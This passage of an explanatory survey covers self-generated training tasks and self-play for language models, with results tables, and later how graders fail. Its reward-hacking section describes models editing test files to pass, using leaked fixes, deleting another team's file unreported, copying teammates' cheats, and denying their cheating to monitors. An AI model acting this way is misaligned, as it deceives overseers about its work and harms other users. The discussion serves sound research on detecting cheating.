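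To make a task, the system often starts with the solution. A language model maps how the tools depend on one another. For example, looking up an order requires an order number, which another tool supplies. The system takes a random walk through this map, favouring strong connections, and runs the resulting sequence of tools on the database. The language model then writes a request that the sequence would satisfy, without naming the tools, and the result of the run becomes the correct answer. For jobs that need loops or conditions, the model instead writes a request, a Python program that fulfils it, and a second program that checks answers.

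An agent attempts each task five times, and the system keeps the task if at least two attempts succeed. This removes many broken tasks, but it would also remove many hard ones. A sound task with a solve rate of 10 per cent has about an 8 per cent chance of being kept. At a solve rate of 2 per cent, which some of Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept, the chance is about 0.4 per cent. This filter does little harm if the checking agent is much stronger than the model in training, but it would be a serious problem for a lab that wanted its best model to check the tasks it would train on.

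The finished tasks seem harder than this filter should allow. Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, a strong model from ByteDance, solved most of them only once in ten attempts. The system may have made tasks harder after checking them, in which case the check didn't cover the final versions.

Dong and colleagues used the environments to train two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They first trained the models to imitate 40,000 recorded attempts by another ByteDance model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, and then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 synthetic tasks.

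To find weaknesses in the trained model, the system next picks five environments from each of 20 categories, writes new tasks for them and tests the model on those tasks. GPT-OSS-120B reads the failure records, ranks the environments that gave the most trouble, and writes guidelines for tasks that require the skills the trained model lacks. If the model often fails to update a record, for example, the guidelines can call for more tasks that require an update. The system can also enlarge the database. The model then trains on the new tasks, and the cycle repeats.

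Dong and colleagues ran two rounds of this and reported these scores, in per cent, for the 14B model:

| Benchmark | Original Qwen3-14B | Before the rounds | After one | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 32.4 | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.4 |
| BFCL V4 (using software tools) | 41.0 | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.8 |
| MCP-Mark, database section | 9.5 | 29.5 | 36.3 | 38.1 |

The final τ²-Bench score of 65.4 matches the average for retail and telecoms tasks alone, whereas other models' averages also include airline tasks. With airline tasks included, the final score is 60.9. Dong and colleagues also describe the effect of the two rounds using a different pair of scores, a rise from 45.3 to 50.5, but the gain is the same 5.2 points.

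The 8.6-point improvement on MCP-Mark amounts to fewer than two extra tasks solved, since its database section appears to have only 21 tasks, judging by the scores reported there. Agent-World also didn't compare its method with an equal amount of training on untargeted tasks, which might have produced some of the same gains. However, the two rounds did improve EnvScaler-8B, a model from another project, by 2.4 to 5.6 points on these benchmarks, so the method can also help models that Agent-World hasn't already trained.

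Adding environments seems to have helped too. The average score across four test areas rose from 18.4 per cent with none to 38.5 per cent with about 2,000, and the marked jumps came between 10 and 500. But the original Qwen3-8B also averaged 18.4 per cent there, so the rise probably includes what the model learned by imitating Doubao.

Agent-World also offers some evidence on whether a model can build environments that train a better model than itself. The builder, GPT-OSS-120B, scores 4.7 per cent on MCP-Mark overall and 55.0 on τ²-Bench. The trained 14B model, about an eighth of its size, surpasses it on both, with 13.3 and 60.9. The builder's work doesn't account for all of this result, because the 40,000 Doubao attempts came from elsewhere. The trained model remained far behind the best systems of the time, such as GPT-5.2, which scored 53.1 on MCP-Mark.

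The same tests suggest that simulated environments can be a poor substitute. Simulator-8B, which was trained in environments simulated by a language model, scored 23.9 per cent on BFCL V4, against 40.4 per cent for the original Qwen3-8B. This is weak evidence, because the developers of a competing method ran the test and the models' training differed in other ways.

### Making a task harder, easier or just different

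*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of how to rewrite an existing task to suit the model in training. It starts with 100 command-line tasks, each with data files, a solution, tests and a container. The system estimates the model's solve rate from several attempts at a task, then chooses among six kinds of rewrite. The new task can be harder, easier or merely different, and in each case it can use the same skill or a neighbouring one.

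For each rewrite, the system predicts a new solve rate, *p*. Staying with the same skill shifts the rate by 0.25, moving to a neighbouring skill shifts it by about 0.16, and a merely different task leaves it unchanged. The system then scores the rewrite by how close *p* is to one half, where successes and failures are equally common:

*score = exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.2²))*

A task with a solve rate of 0.75 should therefore become harder, because its predicted solve rate then falls to 0.5, which scores 1. A task that the model always solves can fall only to 0.75 in one step, which scores 0.46. Wu and colleagues assumed these shifts in advance, and they don't claim that every rewritten task will behave as predicted.

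A language model then rewrites the instruction, data files, solution, tests and container together. The system accepts the new task if the new solution passes the new tests, which shows that the parts are consistent but not that the task is worth doing. One original task was to repair several corrupted chess games and solve chess puzzles. Its solve rate was 0.53, so the system chose a variation meant to be equally difficult. The new task is to repair a single game, and the instruction identifies the only illegal move (a king moving to f9, a square that doesn't exist) and gives the correct move. The new task passed every check, but it is hard to believe that it is as difficult as the original.

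Wu and colleagues compared their method with three fixed recipes. *Few-shot* always calls for a close variant of the original task, *Self-Instruct* for a new task in the same field, and *Evol-Instruct* for a deeper or broader version. Each method supplied 100 tasks for training the same model, Qwen 3.5 35B. The table shows the percentage of test problems the model solved. Both tb-core and tb-2.0 test command-line work.

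| Source of training tasks | tb-core | tb-2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 40.0 | 23.0 | 73.4 |
| Few-shot | 43.2 | 24.1 | 74.6 |
| Self-Instruct | 45.6 | 27.3 | 75.2 |
| Evol-Instruct | 46.8 | 25.6 | 75.8 |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2 | 29.4 | 77.1 |

All four sets of tasks helped. Envs-FORGE beat the best fixed recipe by 1.3 to 2.4 points, which on SWE-bench Verified is six or seven problems out of 500. Wu and colleagues give no error bars. They also didn't test their system with only the selection step switched off, so the choice of rewrite may not explain the whole lead. The evidence that synthetic tasks help at all is stronger. On tb-core, training with Envs-FORGE improved models of four sizes by 6.8 to 9.2 points.

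### What the tasks cost to generate

The four methods used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 accepted tasks each:

- 2.27 million ÷ 100 ≈ 23,000 tokens per task
- 2.88 million ÷ 100 ≈ 29,000 tokens per task

At $15 per million tokens, a task costs between 34 and 43 cents. Even at $50 per million, it costs less than $1.50, whereas labs typically pay suppliers $200 to $2,000 per task.

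The thousandfold difference in price is partly a difference in product. Wu and colleagues began with complete, working tasks, so the 40 cents pays only for a rewrite. The rewritten tasks can also be very small. One original task required a live logging service with monitoring and automatic file rotation, while the easier version requires only an analysis of saved log files. A supplier's price may also cover expert design, an imitation of a large product and repeated testing for ways to cheat.

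The token count also leaves out the computing needed to build containers, run tests, estimate solve rates and train the model. Mechanize expected training to cost far more than a cheap task. Wu and colleagues didn't train a model on expensive human-built tasks for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how many 40-cent tasks would improve a model as much as one $2,000 task.

### What still came from people

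*Agent-Reflex* (2026) treats a large supply of environments that really run as something researchers can now assume. The systems that provide this supply still use a lot of human work:

| | Agent-World | Scale-SWE | Envs-FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Descriptions of real tools, product documents, web data | Human-written code and fixes from 5,200 projects | 100 existing tasks with solutions and tests |
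| Existing AI models | Qwen3, GPT-OSS-120B, Doubao-Seed-1.8 | Qwen3, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen 3.5 and a model to write the tasks |
| Rules set by the researchers | How to connect tools, what to keep, how to search for weaknesses | Which projects to use, what each agent must do | The six rewrites, the assumed shifts, the target of one half |
| Human checking | Three people helped sort environments into categories | Four doctoral students audited 100 tasks | None reported |
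| Measure of success | 23 benchmarks chosen by the researchers | SWE-bench Verified | tb-core, tb-2.0 and SWE-bench Verified |

Most of this work doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Once researchers have written the prompts and rules, the same system can produce ten times as many tasks with little more human labour, so in that sense the building work can fairly be called "self-made".

It describes the content much less accurately. Scale-SWE can use only changes that a programmer has already made. Agent-World can produce many variations on booking a hotel, but it takes its themes from services that somebody has already described and fills its databases with public or invented information. People also decided which skills were worth having when they chose the benchmarks. Agent-World's search for weaknesses can find a badly learned skill within its 20 categories, but it can't detect a valuable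 kind of work that is missing from all of them.

The model that builds the environments doesn't improve either. Liu and colleagues distinguish between making an AI system better at its tasks and making it better at producing further improvements. In Agent-World, GPT-OSS-120B builds the environments and diagnoses the failures in every round, and the newly trained model never takes over, though other researchers have trained the model that sets the tasks. A stronger test of self-improvement would have the trained model build the next set of environments, then compare how much a fresh model learns from those and from the original set.

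## Can a model set its own curriculum without running dry?

In *self-play*, unlike in Agent-World, the model that makes the tasks also learns. A *proposer* sets tasks, a *solver* attempts them, and training rewards the proposer for tasks that the solver can learn from. One model often plays both roles. The proposer can in principle keep the curriculum at the right difficulty for as long as the solver improves, but proposers have tended to settle into repeating a few kinds of task.

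### Why difficulty matters

Under the simple weighting described earlier (a rollout's score minus the average), a task with solve rate *p* has an average squared weight of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of the scores. This is a rough measure of how much a model can learn by comparing its attempts. For 64 rollouts:

| Solve rate | Expected successes | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure | Variance |
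|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 3.2 | +0.95 | −0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 50% | 32 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 64 | 0 | – | 0 |

A task with a solve rate of 5 per cent has about a fifth of the variance of one at 50 per cent, and all 64 rollouts have a 4 per cent chance of failing. A common variant of the method partly corrects for the low variance by dividing the weights by the standard deviation, √(*p*(1 − *p*)). A success at 5 per cent then gets a weight of about 4.4, and every task with mixed results has the same overall influence. But a task at 5 per cent yields only about three successes, so training may reinforce whatever those attempts happened to have in common. Dividing doesn't help at 0 or 100 per cent, because every weight is zero.

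Barber and Denain reported a working range of success rates from 2 or 3 per cent to about 70 per cent. Variance alone doesn't explain this range, because it is 0.21 at a success rate of 70 per cent and only 0.02 at 2 per cent. A likely reason for the range is that a very hard task becomes more useful as the model improves, while the model has little left to learn from a task it already solves 70 per cent of the time.

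### A loop that writes its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave one language model both roles and had it invent puzzles about short Python programs. Each cycle works roughly like this:

1. Show the model a few of its earlier puzzles and ask for a different one, consisting of a program and an input.
2. Run the program twice. Discard the puzzle if the program crashes, uses a forbidden library or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, store the program, input and output.
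3. Hide one of the three parts and have the model try several times to recover it.
4. Check each attempt by running code.
5. Reward the model as solver for correct attempts, and as proposer according to the solve rate.
6. Adjust the model using both sets of rewards, and start again.

When the program is hidden, the solver sees a description and some input-output examples, and must write a program that also works on examples it hasn't seen. The researchers supplied the first puzzle, a program that returns its input unchanged. The model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code, so "zero data" here means no human-written practice problems.

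If *s* is the solve rate, the proposer's reward is

*reward = 1 − s* when 0 < *s* < 1, and 0 when *s* is 0 or 1.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, instead trained two copies of a model separately, one to write mathematics questions and the other to answer them. No program supplies the correct answers. R-Zero takes a vote among the solver's own attempts and treats the most common answer as correct. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives the proposer's reward as

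*reward = 1 − 2 |m − ½|*,

where *m* is the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. R-Zero also has a penalty for repetitive wording.

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts, and the correct answer is also the most common one:

| Correct attempts | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

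Zhao and colleagues say their reward favours moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to tasks the solver almost never solves. R-Zero's reward is highest when half the attempts agree.

The two methods differ more when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 12, and the solver's eight attempts give 15 four times, 12 twice, and 7 and 9 once each. Absolute Zero gives the proposer a reward of 0.75 and trains the solver towards 12. R-Zero gives the proposer the maximum reward of 1 and trains the solver towards 15.

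### What the first loops achieved

Absolute Zero raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on code and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though every training puzzle was about code. The overall gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. On a Llama model, however, Absolute Zero added 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 added by human-written problems.

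Some of these gains may come from bringing out abilities the models already had. The general-purpose version of the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.8 before any further training, and its developer's ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 46.7.

R-Zero's results show more directly whether the loop keeps working, because *R-Zero*'s project page gives the average score on general reasoning tests after each round:

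| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.10 | 34.49 |
| Trained on questions from an untrained proposer | 30.83 | 36.43 |
| After round 1 | 34.27 | 37.93 |
| After round 2 | 34.92 | 38.45 |
| After round 3 | 34.64 | 38.73 |

The smaller model gained 7.2 points in the first round and 0.7 in the second, then lost 0.3 in the third. The larger model gained 3.4, 0.5 and 0.3. An untrained proposer produced nearly half of each model's best gain. Training the proposer clearly helped, but gains had nearly stopped by the third round.

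### Why Go was easier

Self-play had its greatest successes in board games. AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so the games stayed evenly matched without anyone adjusting the difficulty. The rules of Go are fixed and determine who has won, so AlphaZero didn't need a vote or a judging model. Every game was also practice at exactly the skill its developers wanted. A model that proposes open-ended tasks, however, has to invent the rules and the test of success, and it has no final result that shows whether the task was worth learning.

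Researchers studied this problem in simple simulated worlds before studying it in language models. POET (2019) evolved obstacle courses alongside the simulated walkers that had to cross them. PAIRED (2020) trained a designer to lay out mazes, but the designer could only choose among settings that people had specified. OMNI-EPIC (2024) removed that restriction by having language models write whole environments as code, and another model decided whether each new task was interesting enough to keep. That model was fixed, so it couldn't learn from which tasks proved useful.

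PAIRED also introduced *regret* as the reward for its designer. Regret is the gap between the learner's score and the score of a stronger player in the same maze. Rewarding regret avoids a basic flaw in rewarding difficulty, which is that a task can be hard even when there is nothing to learn. For example, the solve rate for guessing a coin toss stays at 50 per cent, which gives it the highest possible variance, but its regret is zero because no player can do better than chance.

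### SPADE's hints

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, adapted regret to language models. One model writes a complete game as a Python program, which sets up the starting position, responds to each move and scores the result. The model also writes a hint of a few sentences. Then it plays the game 16 times with the hint and at least 16 times without, and

*regret = average score with the hint − average score without it*.

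In one logged game, the average rose from 0.00 without the hint to 1.00 with it, a regret of 1. In another, it rose from 0.30 to 0.65, a regret of 0.35. Regret is zero if the model always wins without the hint or can't win even with it.

The designer could exploit this reward because it writes both the game and the hint. For example, it could build an arbitrary password into a game and hint at it, producing a large regret without teaching anything useful elsewhere. The instructions forbid hints that give the exact answer, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the hint in their first example gives away almost the whole method.

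Regret also has a weight of only 0.4 in the reward that SPADE uses. The other 0.6 depends on whether the model wins between 40 and 60 per cent of its games, so a coin-tossing game would still earn about 0.6 out of 1. Regret mainly helps to choose among games that are already about the right difficulty.

Before writing a game, the designer reads a passage from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents. It also receives earlier games that had high regret, which it can vary. Training lasted 400 steps with 24 games at a time. The designer replaced the games every four steps, so it wrote up to 2,400 in all.

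Liu and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter model on eight sets of problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 50.2 |
| Fixed set of games written by the original model | 51.4 |
| 400 environments built by researchers, with adjustable difficulty | 53.0 |
| Fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without its memory of earlier games | 53.2 |
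| SPADE without the documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without the memory or designer training | 40.5 |

SPADE's model learned more from its own changing games than from a fixed set made by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. This suggests that adjusting games to the learner can matter more than the designer's general ability. The comparison doesn't show that the weaker model is a better designer, because GPT-5.5 had no chance to adjust its games.

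About four-fifths of the 8.1-point gain came from four of the eight tests, which are collections of generated puzzles fairly close to the training games. The average gain on the other four, which cover competition mathematics, science and programming, was 2.9 points. SPADE's lead over the researchers' environments grew from 1.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter model to 5.3 for the largest, partly because those environments made the largest model worse at competition mathematics.

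In a separate experiment, the designer wrote sets of simulated office and software tools instead of games. The largest model's score rose from 62.0 to 75.9 per cent on ACEBench-Agent, whose tasks closely resemble those the model had trained on. Its score rose only from 49.0 to 52.6 per cent on τ²-Bench, the customer-service test also used to evaluate Agent-World.

The timing of peak performance tells us more about running dry than the best scores do. Without either the memory or the documents, performance peaked around step 111 and then declined. With GPT-5.5's fixed games, it peaked around step 175. The full system remained strongest late in the 400 steps. Even then, only about a third of its games had a win rate between 20 and 80 per cent, so most of what it wrote was too easy, too hard or unusable.

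This version of self-play did harm, scoring 40.5, well below the original model. Its games were as varied as the full system's, so a lack of variety can't be the cause. An untrained designer isn't enough to explain the harm either, because the original model's fixed set of games helped slightly. Training a model only to play may gradually damage its ability to write good games, and the bad games may then damage its play. This test can't establish the cause, because SPADE removed two components at once.

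### When every question becomes the same question

Without documents, SPADE's proposer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row between steps 290 and 312. Liu and colleagues also estimated how many distinct environments it produced per hundred written. The estimate was about 68 with the documents and 4 without them.

Repetition can also be harder to detect. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, divided competition mathematics into 128 topics by grouping problems with similar meanings, then sorted R-Zero's questions into them. Before self-play, the original model's questions covered 89 topics. Afterward, R-Zero's covered only 65, and a single topic held 951 questions, nearly two-fifths of the total. Nearly all of these asked for the smallest whole number *n* that makes one polynomial divisible by another. R-Zero's penalty for repetition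 compares wording within a batch, so it misses a question that returns later with a new polynomial, a problem researchers call the *diversity illusion*.

One of the five examples Mishra prints asks for the smallest *n* such that *xⁿ* + 1 is divisible by *x*² + *x* + 1. There is no such *n*, because the roots of *x*² + *x* + 1 are cube roots of 1, and no power of a cube root of 1 equals −1. A loop that relies on voting has no independent way to check this, so if enough attempts agree on a number, it will train the solver to give that number.

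Mishra's remedy, called Prism, multiplies the reward for a question of suitable difficulty by

*1 + 5 × exp(−n/n̄)*,

where *n* is the recent number of questions in that topic and *n̄* is the average across topics. A question in an untouched topic earns six times the basic reward, one in an average topic about 2.8 times, and one in a heavily used topic hardly more than the basic amount. Prism covered 107 topics. It scored 81.0 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, against 79.6 for R-Zero, and 61.3 against 57.3 on the AMC, an American school competition.

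These improvements are less secure than they look. Prism's map of topics comes from about 12,500 human-written problems, so it no longer works from zero data. When Mishra changed the 5 in the formula to 1 or 8, Prism did worse than R-Zero on MATH-500. And two teams that ran R-Zero on the same model got very different results:

| Qwen3-4B on the AMC | Original score | After R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra | 47.5 | 57.3 |
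| Wei and colleagues | 47.7 | 47.8 |

One team measured a gain of almost ten points from R-Zero, and the other measured none. The teams may have used different settings, but their results differ by more than twice Prism's advantage over R-Zero on the same test.

Prism may also have run too briefly to show whether its remedy lasts. It trained the proposer for only 24 steps, whereas SPADE's proposer without documents was repeating its maze after about 290 steps. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ivison (2026) in which proposers eventually learned to exploit explicit rewards for variety, and supplying outside documents worked the longest. A proposer can score well on a measure of variety without making its tasks more useful, but it has little control over which document it will read next.

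### When the solver learns its own mistakes

Variety doesn't help if the answers are wrong. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that unguided self-play could produce longer and longer questions while mathematics scores stopped improving. In one example, the proposer added a story to a problem without adding anything to solve. They also describe how voting can reinforce errors. If four of eight attempts give one answer and three give another, R-Zero's proposer gets the full reward because half the attempts agree. But changing a single vote could produce a tie, so the answer treated as correct is close to arbitrary.

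DiagEvo keeps a question only if the solver's most common answer is well ahead of the second most common. Another language model then compares a failed attempt with one that reached the most common answer, and records where the reasoning went wrong. The proposer sets new questions about the mistakes that recur most often. On Qwen3-8B, DiagEvo averaged 72.3 per cent across five mathematics tests, against 67.8 for R-Zero and 63.4 for the original model. It doesn't use outside questions or documents, but it depends on an outside model that has had more training than the solver. Because its filter measures agreement between attempts, a mistake that most of them share will also pass.

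Other researchers have changed the proposer's reward. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) bases it on disagreement among several solvers instead of one solver's inconsistency. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* trains models to use tools on images, and criticizes R-Zero's reward for measuring only how confused the solver is. A question can be confusing without giving the solver any reason to use a tool.

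Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that systems improve themselves most where they have the most reliable way to check results. They attribute both the loss of variety and the reinforcement of errors to weak checking. The failures of voting fit this conclusion, but the available comparison between R-Zero and Absolute Zero supports it less clearly. Absolute Zero checks every answer by running code, yet it averaged 52.8 per cent across nine tests, slightly below R-Zero's 53.8, in the results that Wei and colleagues compiled for Qwen3-8B. The tests favour R-Zero, which practises mathematics directly, so practising the right subject may matter more than having reliable answers.

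### Can a closed loop produce anything new?

Liu and colleagues give a general reason to expect self-play to run out of new tasks. A proposer that sees only its own output can draw only on what it has already learned, so it drifts towards the patterns it tends to produce. If this were a strict limit, a model without outside material could never improve much.

AlphaZero shows that computing can produce knowledge that is new to the learner without any new information from outside. The rules of its games and its learning program are short, and in a purely mathematical sense they implied everything it later learned. But working out those implications took an enormous number of games, and the trained network stores the results in a form it can use immediately. The challenge for a proposer is to find the useful implications among an endless supply of useless ones.

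*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme version of this. SPADE and Absolute Zero start with models already trained on much of the internet, whereas this paper started with two small models whose parameters were random, and trained them without any human text, images or sound. The *generator* writes programs in a minimal language. Most instructions in the language are single characters that move along a row of memory cells, change a value, repeat a step, or read or print a byte (a number from 0 to 255). The *learner* tries to predict each byte that the programs print.

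The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict. But a program can always make its output harder to predict by adding random bytes, which is the coin-tossing problem again. Their final reward is higher when new output would push the learner's parameters strongly in the direction they have moved over the second half of training so far. The generator therefore gets little reward for familiar output, which hardly moves the parameters, or for random bytes, which push them in no consistent direction.

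The generator did find useful patterns. By round 512, it had written programs that print Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences (with values wrapping around after 255). The researchers also drew 164 million programs at random, and none printed any of these four sequences. They then tested whether the generator's programs had become better training data by training new learners on collections from successive stages of the generator's training. Learners given programs from later stages predicted real text, sound and images better. This is close to the test of self-improvement that Agent-World lacked, though with far simpler material.

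### Steady progress from a very low start

Cowsik and colleagues measure prediction in bits per byte, where lower is better and random guessing costs 8. They found that the learner's error on each kind of real data followed a formula of the same form as in ordinary language-model training:

*L = E + A × C^(−α)*.

Here *L* is the error, *C* is the amount of computing, and *E* is a floor that the error can't fall below, however much computing is used. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times the computing removes about 25 per cent of the remaining distance to the floor. Published values for ordinary training on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, or about 10 to 20 per cent. Self-play therefore approached its floor at least as fast, but its floor is higher, because a model that was never trained on English can't have learned English words.

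The learners' skill is very low. In one set of experiments, a group of 1-million-parameter learners reached 5.34 bits per byte on web text. A predictor that knew only how often each character occurs in English would reach around 4.5 or 5, and large language models trained on text typically need less than 1. The largest models in the study had fewer than 25 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading language model. After seeing enough examples, the learners could reverse a short string or add two numbers, but they couldn't hold a conversation or write software.

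A control experiment also raises doubts about how much the reward contributes. When Cowsik and colleagues shuffled the rewards randomly among programs, the error on text rose only to 5.96, compared with 7.75 for training on random programs. About three-quarters of the improvement over random programs therefore remained with shuffled rewards. For images, a little over a third remained, so the reward mattered more there.

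Self-play might still be useful as preparation for ordinary training. A model that began with self-play needed 421 million bytes of image data to converge, compared with 588 million for one that began from random parameters. For sound, the figures were 320 million and 496 million. These savings don't count the computing used for self-play, and most of the difference in quality had disappeared by the end of training. The researchers also used real text and DNA to choose their training settings, though never to train the models directly.

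Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge that a model learns from real data. Some patterns, such as copying, repetition and nesting, occur almost everywhere, and a model can discover them by computing alone. Other knowledge is specific to one world, such as what a word means or what a hotel charges for a late cancellation. They say this second kind must eventually come from contact with that world, and they don't propose self-play as a replacement for natural data. SPADE's documents supply some of this knowledge in writing, which may partly explain why its games stayed varied while the closed version's did not.

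## Who checks the answers when no person wrote the task?

Outside documents can keep a proposer's tasks varied, but a grader still has to decide whether each answer is right, and training reinforces whatever the grader passes. When the vote in R-Zero produced a wrong answer, training moved the solver towards it just as it would have towards a right one. A person who writes a task usually knows what a good answer looks like, but an AI that writes one has to build in a way to check the answer or leave the decision to another AI.

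A grader's occasional mistakes do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose it passes every correct attempt and also a share *f* of the wrong ones. At a true solve rate of *s*, the share of passes that are genuine is

*s / (s + (1 − s) × f)*.

With *f* at 5 per cent:

| True solve rate | Genuine share of passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 2% | 29% |

Some labs will accept a solve rate as low as 2 per cent. At that level, this grader would reinforce about seven bad attempts for every three good ones. The effects of the bad attempts partly cancel out over many tasks when the attempts go wrong in different ways, but not when the same trick gets past the grader every time.

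### How a model learns to cheat

A model can learn reward hacking by accident. Suppose it tries 64 times to fix a bug and never succeeds, but one attempt edits the test file so that it always reports success. The average score is about 0.016. Under the simple weighting described earlier, the attempt with the edit gets +0.984 and each of the others gets −0.016, so training reinforces only the edit. As the model repeats it, the solve rate climbs, and a developer who watches only the scores would think the model is getting better at fixing bugs.

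A model can also cheat by solving a task with information it shouldn't have had, such as a human engineer's fix left in a repository's history. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this *solution contamination*. A model can also follow an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and filed no report.

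Cheating was still a top concern for the people Barber and Denain interviewed, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, shows how often current models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes figures for four more models, taken from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests.

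| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best models seldom cheat, but training gives them many chances. If a model cheats in 0.8 per cent of rollouts, the chance of at least one cheat in 64 rollouts is about 40 per cent. At 4.1 per cent, it is about 93 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide to training, because the opportunities to cheat depend on how well the environment is built. The harm may also spread beyond the task. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

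Cheating also depends heavily on the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents, using six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". If a lab had thousands of AI agents building environments from a shared record of earlier work, a cheat could therefore spread through the record even after a reviewer had caught it.

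Developers can have another model watch for cheating. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a language model read everything the tested models had thought and done during security tests. They treat the resulting counts as minimums because the monitor can miss cases. All five models cheated. When asked about it afterwards, the models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, so asking the model that did the task is evidently a poor check. The institute also warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect, The Decoder reports.

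### Setting a problem harder than one can solve

The main reason to think AI can check its own tasks is that checking is often much easier than solving. Most people can multiply 7,919 by 6,841 on paper in a few minutes. Given only the product, 54,173,879, they might need days to recover the two numbers. Someone who has done the multiplication can therefore set a problem they would struggle to solve, and can mark the answer at a glance.

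The same trick works for some AI research tasks. In their interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Greenblatt about large training runs that had reportedly failed because of subtle bugs. Greenblatt suggested planting such a bug in a training recipe, having a model look for it, and using a rubric to score whether the model found it. He said it wouldn't surprise him if labs already did this.

For example, the task-maker could start with code that trains a small language model on eight machines, each reading a different eighth of the data. It changes one line so that all eight read the same eighth. The code still runs without errors, but the trained model is worse because it has seen only that eighth of the data. The task-maker trains both versions to confirm the difference, records which line it changed and why that matters, and deletes the evidence of the change. The solver then receives the faulty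 code and its poor results, and has to explain what went wrong.

The grader compares the solver's explanation with the record of the planted bug. It needs to recognise that "every machine is reading the same data" describes that bug, but neither the grader nor the task-maker needs to be able to find it. A stricter grader could also apply the solver's repair, retrain the model and check whether the results recover.

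A planted answer also helps builders tell whether a task that no attempt has solved is impossible or just too hard for now. One founder told Barber and Denain that a zero solve rate is worrying unless someone else has solved the task without seeing the answer. A task made by planting a bug has a known solution, which is to undo the change, so a lab can safely keep the task until its models improve.

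The rubric has to limit the number of guesses or penalise wrong ones, because otherwise a solver could list forty suspicious lines and include the right one by luck. The original code may also contain a real bug that nobody noticed, and a solver that reports it would score zero. Retraining with the solver's repair would catch some of these cases. Greenblatt added that some bugs show up only in a moderately large experiment, so each check takes a lot of compute.

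More fundamentally, the task-maker can plant only the kinds of bug it can generate. SWE-smith's planted bugs included too many simple logic errors. A model trained on such bugs might become excellent at finding them but still miss an unusual interaction that ruins a real training run. Greenblatt expects the skill to transfer, but he thinks decisions about the largest training runs are the hardest part of AI research to check.

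Planted answers also work outside code. An AI could add a clause to a contract that contradicts an earlier one, or alter a figure in a set of accounts, and ask the solver to find the problem. In each case, it damages a working document in a known way. This method teaches a model to find faults, but not to draft a contract that both parties will still be happy with in five years, because the task-maker has no record of the right answer for that task.

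Researchers can plant loopholes as well as bugs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds known opportunities to cheat to a set of command-line tasks, so a program can detect when a model uses one. This avoids relying on human inspection or a judging model, both of which can be wrong. The program can't detect cheating through loopholes that the researchers didn't plant, which are the ones a builder most needs to know about.

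### What a program can check

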